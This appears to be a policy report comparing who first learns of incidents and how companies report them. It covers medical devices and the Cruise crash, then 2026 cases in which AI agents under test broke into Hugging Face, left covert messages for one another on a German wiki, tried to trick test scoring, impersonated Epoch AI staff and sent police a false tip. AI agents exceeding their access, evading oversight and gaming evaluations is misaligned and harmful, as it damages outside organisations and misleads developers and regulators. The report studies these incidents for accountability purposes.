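A power morcellator is a spinning blade inside a tube. Surgeons use it to cut tissue into pieces that fit through a small incision, often when treating fibroids, noncancerous growths in the uterus. Occasionally an apparent fibroid is really a uterine sarcoma, a cancer that is hard to diagnose before surgery. The blade can then scatter cancerous tissue through the abdomen, which makes the patient much less likely to survive long-term.

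GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017) traced how the FDA learned of the cancer risk. GAO's timeline doesn't include the earliest known warning to a manufacturer. The Cancer Letter (2015), a newsletter on cancer research and policy, reported that the pathologist Robert Lamparter alerted the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Ethicon to potential problems in 2006.

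| Date | What happened | What the FDA knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | The first power morcellator goes on sale | Knows that the device can spread tissue, but thinks hidden cancer is rare |
| 2006 | Lamparter warns Ethicon | Has no reports of spread cancer |
| 2012 | A study at one hospital finds hidden sarcomas at nine times the rate surgeons were quoting to patients | Still has no reports |
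| November 2013 | Someone notifies the FDA of a patient whose cancer a morcellator may have spread | Hears of such a case for the first time |
| December 2013 | The Wall Street Journal publishes the patient's story | Receives the first formal reports |
| April 2014 | | Estimates that 1 in 350 women having fibroid surgery has a hidden sarcoma, and discourages using morcellators on them |
| July 2014 | Ethicon withdraws its morcellators worldwide | |
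| November 2014 | | Warns against most uses on fibroids, and states that spreading a hidden cancer is a reportable injury |

The FDA began studying the risk after two married physicians, Hooman Noorchashm and Amy Reed, came forward, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA lax oversight put women at risk of cancer watchdog agency says*. Neither the company nor a hospital had made the matter public. The FBI later looked into what Johnson & Johnson had known and interviewed Lamparter, according to newspaper stories summarized in Drugwatch's *GAO to Investigate Morcellators, FDA Clearance Process* (2015).

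### Why nobody clearly had to report

Everyone who might have reported a case had a plausible reason to think the rules did not require it. Surgeons have no personal duty to report. Officials at two hospitals and a physicians' group told GAO that before November 2014, doctors would probably not have considered these cases reportable, because the morcellator had cut and removed tissue as intended.

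A hospital had to report a serious injury to the manufacturer only if someone connected the injury with the device. The patient had cancer before the operation, so the disease was easy to blame. Individual surgeons also saw few cases. At the FDA's rate of 1 in 350, a surgeon doing 50 of these operations a year would see a hidden sarcoma about once in seven years.

Manufacturers had no malfunction to report, because the devices had not failed. A general warning about what a device might do isn't an injury report either. If Lamparter had named patients whose cancer had spread, Ethicon's duty to report would have been much clearer.

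The FDA reads the rules more strictly and requires a report even if a device was only a possible factor in an injury. In December 2015 the agency began inspecting 17 hospitals, five of them because of morcellator cases. It found that some hospitals had not sent required reports and that staff often didn't know the rules. Marcia Crosse, who directed GAO's health care team, told Ong that the reporting system had failed "because reports were not being filed" (*Marcia Crosse*, 2017).

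A copy of Lamparter's warning might not have been enough to make the FDA act in 2006. The agency already knew that morcellators could spread tissue, and GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the risk or the need to remove every fragment. What the FDA lacked was a good estimate of how often fibroid patients had a hidden cancer. But when it finally made one, it used nine studies from a search that ended in 2011. So most of the evidence had been available for years, and the first reports mattered mainly because they made the agency look. (Professional societies dispute the FDA's figure, and one prefers a risk of 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000.)

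### Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics makes ventilators and CPAP and BiPAP machines, which push air through a mask to help people breathe, often while they sleep. Many of these machines contained polyurethane foam to muffle noise. The foam could break down and release particles or gases that patients might inhale. In June 2021 the company announced a recall of more than 15 million machines.

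The FDA inspected the company's plant in Pennsylvania that autumn. It cited complaints and tests going back to 2015 in the list of observations it gave the company, but cautioned that the observations were not a final decision about whether Philips had complied with the rules (FDA, 2021). The agency later counted the company's reports in *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (FDA, 2024).

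| Date | What Philips Respironics learned or did | What it told the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to April 2021 | Received the complaints and test results below | 30 reports linked to foam breakdown, none mentioning an injury or death |
| October 2015 | Received two complaints about ventilators, whose foam turned out to be brittle | |
| November 2015 | Learned that another Philips company had begun special maintenance because of crumbling foam | |
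| August 2016 | Had a laboratory report that this type of foam stands up badly to heat and humidity | |
| July 2020 | Had an internal assessment that the risks from degraded foam "are of concern" | |
| December 2020 | Had a second assessment, that the foam "presents a significant biological risk" | |
| April 2021 | Decided to act on the foam | That it intended to take action |
| June 2021 | Announced the recall | A formal recall report |

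Reports rose sharply after April 2021. The FDA received more than 21,000 in the next 13 months and another 48,000 in the three months after that. By the end of September 2023 it had received more than 116,000, including 561 reports of deaths.

Philips told Sleep Review that complaints rose steeply after its public statements in April and June 2021. That is plausible, because someone with a persistent cough who hears about the recall has a new reason to suspect the machine. These figures therefore don't mean that Philips had been withholding reports of 116,000 incidents. The FDA also warns that such reports usually can't show what caused an illness.

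The inspection is better evidence of delay. The FDA's inspectors listed at least 14 occasions between April 2016 and January 2021 when Philips knew of possible problems with foam or gases and did either an inadequate risk analysis or none. Citeline's *Damning FDA-483* reports that the inspectors also cited some 222,000 complaints of particles and other contaminants that the company had not formally investigated. Some of these complaints may have had nothing to do with foam, but nobody could tell without an investigation.

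Philips replied that earlier complaints about foam were "limited" and that it had handled them "on a case-by-case basis", according to NBC Chicago. Philips (2023) said it became aware of "the issue and its potential significance" in early 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the assessments of July and December 2020, although those may have taken time to reach senior managers.

The gap in the rules comes from the phrase "potential significance". A malfunction that hurts nobody is reportable only if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm, and deciding that requires a risk analysis. A company that never does the analysis may go years without reaching the conclusion that would oblige it to report.

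The danger of the foam is a separate question. Philips told Sleep Review that it had assumed a reasonable worst case when it announced the recall. Its *Respironics FAQ* (2026) states that extra tests requested by the FDA have confirmed earlier findings, while tests on ventilators continue. Even if the foam proves less harmful than the company feared, the FDA could not have judged that in 2016 from results it didn't have.

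Philips itself told the FDA about the foam, but inspectors had to establish how far back the warnings went. ProPublica reports that FDA inspectors had already cited the company for failing to hand over reports about CT scanners and defibrillators.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

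Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services. The other main regulators were NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

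| Time | What Cruise knew | What officials saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The crash happens, and a contractor later photographs a trail of blood | |
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | A safety manager posts in a chat group of 77 staff that the car moved, apparently with the woman under it | |
| 6:00 a.m. | A meeting of more than 100 staff discusses the dragging | |
| 9:05 a.m. | | Mayor's office: a video with connection problems, and no mention of dragging |
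| 10:30 a.m. | | NHTSA: a video that cuts out before the dragging, and no mention of it |
| 11:30 a.m. | | DMV: a video whose length is in dispute, and no mention of dragging |
| 12:30 p.m. | | Utilities commission: a phone call with no mention of dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | | NHTSA: the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | | NHTSA: the first written report, with no mention of dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | | City police, fire and transport officials: the full video, and a "yes" when they ask whether the car moved with the woman underneath |
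| 10 October | | NHTSA: a second report that "there are no updates" |
| 19 October | | Utilities commission: the full video, and a written answer that mentions pulling over but not dragging |
| 3 November | GM has urged Cruise to include the dragging | NHTSA: a third report, in which the car pulls over, "pulling the individual forward" |

(NHTSA dates the second report to 11 October.)

### How a prompt report left out the dragging

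Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash and met NHTSA's one-day deadline for a written report. In a database, its first report would look prompt and complete. The report described the Nissan's part in the crash and the Cruise car's collision with the woman, but left out what happened next. This is the clearest case of framing by omission in the evidence. The omission also broke the reporting rules, because NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

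Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. Staff planned to play the video for officials, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, according to an employee's notes, a senior lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about the second movement, but the video failed and nobody asked. One interviewee recalled a participant saying something like "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

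The 3:30 meeting shows how much depended on a working video. City officials saw all of it and asked about the car's second movement. Two Cruise employees were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". But a clear video might not have been enough on its own. A Cruise executive said the mayor's adviser had noticed that morning that the car moved again but hadn't asked about it, and some DMV officials reportedly looked away in shock.

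It is still uncertain how much of the video the DMV saw. Most of the Cruise staff at that meeting remembered showing the full video, with glitches. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed with them. A search of the presenter's computer did not resolve the disagreement.

Disorganization also played a part. Some of the staff who briefed officials learned of the dragging "on the fly", while the video was playing, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first written report. The lawyer who had called it the biggest issue was among those who had to approve the draft, but nobody discussed adding it. Before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the pedestrian. One answered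 "no", meaning there was no news about her medical condition, but the paralegal thought this meant there was nothing new at all.

NHTSA learned of the dragging by watching the video, which it received about 16 hours after the crash, before the first written report. An accurate description took a month to arrive. The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a city politician, Aaron Peskin. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Cruise had briefed several agencies separately, and one that understood what had happened could tell the others.

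Direct witnesses would not necessarily have given a fuller account. The fire department's crews arrived after the crash and reported what they found. As a result, the department's first public statement described a woman pinned under a driverless car but didn't mention the Nissan, whose involvement helped Cruise's case.

### What the settlements add to Cruise's own investigation

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers criticized Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) but found no evidence that its staff had intended to mislead regulators.

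In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise met certain conditions. Because this was a negotiated settlement, no court tested the evidence of intent.

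Two months earlier, Cruise had agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. After the crash, Cruise had reviewed its earlier reports to the agency and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The state utilities commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

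The Quinn Emanuel report is a company's account of its own conduct, and the firm did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, pointed out that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at GM, which was also the firm's client. The timeline is still valuable because it draws on messages that staff wrote at the time, including many that embarrass the company, but the report's conclusions about motive deserve less trust.

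### Missing, late and partial reports

| Case | What went wrong | Time from the company's first known warning to the regulator's |
|---|---|---|
| Morcellators | The company is not known to have passed on the warning | About seven years, and then from other people |
| Philips | The company passed on the problem late | About five and a half years |
| Cruise | The company passed on part of the incident promptly | About ten hours for the video and 31 days for a written description |

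Philips also belongs partly in the first row, since some of the complaints it never investigated may have been reportable.

The cases call for different remedies. For morcellators, an explicit statement that spreading a hidden cancer counts as a reportable injury would have removed the main excuse for not reporting. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because nobody thought a deadline applied. The FDA issued such a statement in 2014, eight years after Lamparter's warning.

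At Philips, the missing step was the risk analysis. A rule could require companies to assess a recurring fault within a fixed time and send the regulator the result, even if they conclude the fault isn't dangerous. A parallel route would have given the FDA copies of users' complaints, but only the company had the laboratory tests that explained why the foam was crumbling.

The video was the most useful safeguard in the Cruise case. NHTSA could require companies to submit the complete recording with the first report, along with a plain statement of everything the vehicle did until its final stop. Recordings help only if someone at the agency watches them, and they are harder to require when no single recording captures the incident.

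### Why successes are hard to find

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often the company-first route fails. Suppose companies handle 10,000 serious incidents a year and mishandle 100. Investigators might write up three of the 100 and none of the 9,900 that companies handled well. If companies mishandled 5,000, investigators with the same time and money might still write up three.

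The FDA's inspections are a less biased sample because many are routine. GAO reports that 875 device inspections in the 2015 fiscal year checked incident reporting, and inspectors noted problems in 284 of them, about a third. The other two thirds come closest to a count of companies whose reporting worked. But an inspector who samples a company's files may miss an unreported injury, and many of the problems noted may have been minor.

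The morcellator case was also a partial success, because manufacturers did report cases once the danger was public and their duty to report was clear. By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of hidden cancers that the devices had spread, and manufacturers had filed over 88% of them, or about 250. Hospitals had filed at most five, and patients, families and doctors about 28, so the FDA would have received few reports without the manufacturers.

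However, only five of the 285 reports concerned operations after the November 2014 warning. By then surgeons were using morcellators much less, and news coverage and lawsuits probably prompted reports of old cases, as they did for Essure. The company-first route therefore delivered many reports, but nearly all described harm from before the warning.

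## Frontier AI incidents in 2026: who learned first

When a developer's test of its own model goes wrong, usually only the developer sees it. In several incidents in 2026, however, AI agents in training or testing acted on other organisations' websites and computer systems in ways nobody had asked them to. Those organisations had their own records, which makes it possible to ask who learned of each incident first and how the developer described it.

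### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut the agents out, and announced the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI system and states that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible.

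OpenAI learned of the breach from this announcement. Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace unusual activity to a test of agents' hacking skills, and advise that the test need not stop |
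| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find a more serious compromise and take the affected system offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, a software supplier, about a flaw in its product |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert, about activity inside OpenAI, starts a new investigation |
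| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI became aware of the breach on 20 July, a week after it ended. But it had seen signs of related behaviour since May, and those earlier events look like near misses. If a rule had required OpenAI to report them within 15 days, it would have had to report the observation of 26 May by 10 June, a month before the breach, and the alert of 27 June by 12 July, while the breach was under way.

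Such a rule might still not have produced a report. The staff who handled the June alert did not think it serious enough to stop the test, so they probably would not have thought it worth reporting to a regulator. The technical report also states that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, although another team had seen such messages weeks earlier. As at Philips, the company had the information before anyone with the authority to act on it understood it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

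OpenAI told JFrog, the software supplier, before any other outsider. It reported the flaw the day after the second alert, which is normal practice in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI had a more familiar process for telling a vendor about faulty code than for telling a regulator that its agents had found and used the flaw.

### How OpenAI described the breach

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) did not play down the event, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Nobody had publicly named OpenAI as the source, so the company could be the first to disclose its part in the breach, as in the experiments on stealing thunder. But Hugging Face already knew this by then, so silence would have been risky.

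The announcement said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed the breach as it happened. The announcement also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, so a careful reader could work out the correct order. It did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

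The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the breach began. An official who received only one account would have had no reason to ask about the difference.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed questions that the July announcement left open, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long detection had taken, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. The technical report answered these three questions 36 days after the announcement. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it still left out the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

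### What public authorities heard

Hugging Face told law enforcement before it told the public, but did not say which agencies. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had been in touch. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. None of these statements includes a date or names an agency, so outsiders cannot check whether officials heard before 21 July.

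Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official there, told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold", which is mostly limited to incidents that have already caused serious harm. Mission Local reports that the state's attorney general opened an investigation. California might therefore learn more through its general legal powers than through its reporting law.

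Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, because the main model involved was unreleased and the test was internal. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but that report concerned a different event.

### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

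OpenAI asked two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation as well as its findings.

| | Within the agreement | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Related activity in May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
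| The agents | Which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed | Whether similar incidents had happened before, whether the agents would have done worse things, and how training had produced the behaviour |
| The company | | How well its safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, how it investigated, and whether its fixes were adequate |

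OpenAI chose the dates. In practice, the researchers looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was about the test's contribution.

These limits matter most for establishing when OpenAI became aware. The agreed period began a month after an OpenAI team had first seen the agents' messages and ended a week before OpenAI linked its models to the breach. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within that period, but OpenAI's response to them was excluded because the quality of its investigation was out of scope. Outsiders therefore rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of what it learned and when. Cruise, by contrast, hired lawyers who went through its messages to establish this.

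OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It limited them to 30 quotations from the models' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

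The researchers acknowledged that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the plants for their fees, METR depends on developers for access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, criticised this dependence in comments to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Another critic, Peter Wildeford, compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage.

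Auditors in Gujarat invented readings, but nothing suggests that these researchers invented or hid anything. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, which extended a planned two days on site to six, and gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. OpenAI had said in its July announcement that the models were trying to obtain the answers to their test, but the researchers found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring. An invited investigator can evidently correct a company's account within the agreed scope, but the arrangement is weak because the company also sets that scope.

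### The German wiki

The second OpenAI incident began before the first but became known later. For about two months from May, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits by agents on the site.

By June, a moderator of the site had begun deleting the pages, though it is unclear whether the moderator knew that AI agents had written them. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale found the activity while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized behaviour by agents. They gave their findings to Reuters, which published Seetharaman and Satter's story, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, on 4 September.

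Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A spokesperson also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

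The claim that OpenAI knew is based on anonymous sources, but the researchers found separate evidence for it. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI knew before the researchers did, possibly by more than a month. Neither the sources nor the site activity shows exactly when OpenAI found out, and OpenAI has not given a date.

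After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI said it had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the breach. That could be true even if OpenAI already knew about the wiki incident, which involved no comparable break-in, but few readers would have guessed from the statement that such an incident existed.

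### What follows from the word "misalignment"

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, the day after the Reuters story. It called the incident misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. In a statement quoted by Satter, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. It also promised a reporting framework of its own.

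On 7 September the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. As TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, whether the report was late depends on that date. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for particular kinds of incident.

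| If the wiki incident was | Deadline under the code |
|---|---|
| A cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Misalignment without any concrete harm | None that clearly applies |

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI learned of the wiki activity on 10 August. It would have had to report the activity to the Commission by 15 August if it counted as a cybersecurity breach, or by 25 August if it counted as a serious harm. Both dates fall before the Reuters story. If the activity counted only as misalignment, OpenAI could argue that a September report was voluntary and therefore could not be late.

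People can reasonably disagree about which label fits. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' attempts to tamper with the website amounted to attempted hacking, and OpenAI disagreed. "Misalignment" also accurately describes what the agents did, but it refers to the cause of the incident, and most reporting duties depend on the effects. A company that uses the term has therefore not yet addressed whether it had to report the incident. By contrast, a pump maker that files a report under "use error" has at least conceded that there was an event to report.

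It is also unclear whether the duty applies at all. If the agents ran on a model that was not yet on the market, OpenAI could argue that the wiki fell outside the AI Act for the same reason as the Hugging Face breach. TNW found that neither OpenAI nor the Commission had publicly addressed this question.

So the public knows only the first of the three dates. The Commission knows the third, and OpenAI may have told it the second. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do. The report may therefore have given the Commission much more information than anyone else has seen. Congress had also asked OpenAI for information, but the company had no legal duty to provide it, and Congress received none.

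### Anthropic's disclosures in July and October

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that several of its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 records of such tests. Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

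The timing fits the clustering of disclosures that Dye and Sridharan described. Competitors may disclose because their silence has started to look suspicious, or because they search their files for the first time and find something, as a review of 141,000 records suggests happened here. In either case, regulators learned about more than one company because of the first disclosure.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further "unintended actions", two of which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In May and August, a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

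| The false tip | Date |
|---|---|
| The model submits it | 18 July |
| Anthropic detects it | Late September |
| Anthropic notifies the police | 7 October |

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On this account, nobody chose the police website or intended to submit a real tip. The police objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and criticized the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) shows that the department spoke publicly while Anthropic was still planning to publish its own report, so many people read the police's version first.

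Both accounts can be correct, because Anthropic was explaining the cause and the police were complaining about the effect and the delay. The delay lasted 81 days. If "late September" means the 21st or later, Anthropic took at least 65 days to detect the tip and at most 16 to tell the police. A 15-day limit that started on detection would then have shortened the delay by at most one day, because it would not have covered the time before detection. A rule on how soon a developer must look through its own records would have helped, as it would have with Tesla's late crash reports.

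The police and the State Department were arguably the last to understand evidence they had received first. The police had held the tip since 18 July but apparently did not know that a model had written it until Anthropic contacted them. The State Department was in much the same position with the visa applications.

### When both sides could publish

The last case centred on Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, rather than on a large developer. In October, it gave some agents a task that could not be completed. The agents tried to exploit the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published reports on the incident on 13 November.

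Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks the two reports were so candid because each side was certain the other would publish. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave, and Epoch AI proposed that evaluators should get consent before testing, monitor tests while they run, and report fully afterwards, though no law required any of this.

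Milgrom and Roberts would predict something similar, since each side had a reason to reveal whatever the other left out. But Neely, a business adviser, admits that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations could improve their reputations by being open. Also, nobody was hurt, and a company facing a lawsuit might have said less, whatever the other side planned to publish.

The OpenAI incidents suggest that the affected party's ability to publish does matter to a large developer. Hugging Face had already gone public and could identify OpenAI as soon as the two companies had compared evidence, and OpenAI announced its role the next day. DseWiki was almost dormant, so nobody was likely to trace the messages and publicize them, and OpenAI said nothing until researchers and Reuters did so. But the Hugging Face breach was also much more serious, so OpenAI might have announced it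 sooner anyway.

### Who noticed first

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | Who seems to have noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The victim |
| German wiki | From May, for about two months | Undisclosed, reportedly weeks before 4 September | A site moderator saw the pages by June, but OpenAI probably recognised the agents before outside researchers did |
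| Visa applications | May and August | By October | The developer |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | The developer |
| Epoch AI's website | October | By 13 November | Unclear |

By this count, the victim noticed the incident first in one case and the developer did in two, while one case is disputed and one is unclear. No AI regulator was the first to notice any of them. TNW points out that neither the EU's AI Office nor anyone else with a duty to watch had found the wiki.

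The count also does not show that different parties held different pieces of information. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who, and OpenAI had the logs but did not know that a break-in had occurred. The Philadelphia police had a false tip without a source. A hospital and a pump maker know which pump is involved, but the victim of an incident with an AI agent may not know which company to call. A regulator that received reports from both victims and developers could match them. This reason for a parallel reporting route does not apply to most medical devices.

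These five cases are weak evidence of how often each party notices first, because the table can include only disclosed incidents. Suppose there were 100 such incidents in a year. Developers noticed 50 of them first and disclosed five, outsiders noticed ten first and published all ten, and nobody noticed the other 40. The public would then know of 15 incidents, two thirds of them found by outsiders, even though developers had noticed five times as many. If developers had disclosed 40 of their 50, outsiders would have found only a fifth of the publicly known incidents.

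Comparisons between companies have the same problem. When KQED published its article in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had not necessarily avoided such failures, and Meta later disclosed one, according to Mission Local. As with the device makers' backlogs, searching old records can make a developer look worse than its competitors.

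The wiki researchers found the agents' messages by searching public websites, without OpenAI's help, so their list of incidents is separate from any list the company keeps. If a regulator could obtain the company's list, it could use capture-recapture on the two lists to estimate how many incidents both had missed, though only among agents that leave traces on the public internet.

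## Reporting rules for frontier AI and proposals to change them

Legislators wrote most of the rules on reporting AI incidents before the breaches of 2026. Nearly all of them use the company-first route, in which the developer has to notice an incident, decide whether it meets the reporting threshold, and tell the authorities. Some rules also let outsiders report, but only the EU's rules for high-risk systems will require anyone other than the developer to do so.

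| Rule | Who has to notice and decide | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who else may report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anyone | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | State agencies | 72 hours | Nobody else has a duty to | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
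| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a highly capable general-purpose model | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Users and other outsiders | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26(5) and 73 | The organisation using a high-risk system, and its provider | The provider first, then the national authority | Immediately for the user, 2 to 15 days for the provider | The user must report too | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
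| US federal guidance | Developer | Three federal agencies | Immediately, according to the White House task force | Affected outsiders, to the developer | Voluntary |

Another AI system may be the first to notice an incident. The president of METR told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). If an AI monitor flags an agent's behaviour in a log that nobody reads, it is unclear whether the developer has "discovered" it. Tesla's late crash reports raised the same difficulty.

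### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which developers and members of the public can report confidentially. California therefore already has a way to report to the regulator first, but an outsider can rarely tell whether an incident meets the definition. In July, Hugging Face could have reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not that the agent had deceived its developer, because Hugging Face did not know who the developer was.

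Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This gives the state some information about unreleased models. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it less thoroughly. Philips went years without doing the analysis that would have obliged it to report.

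According to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, the laws in New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and no incident so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline makes no difference for incidents that fall outside this definition.

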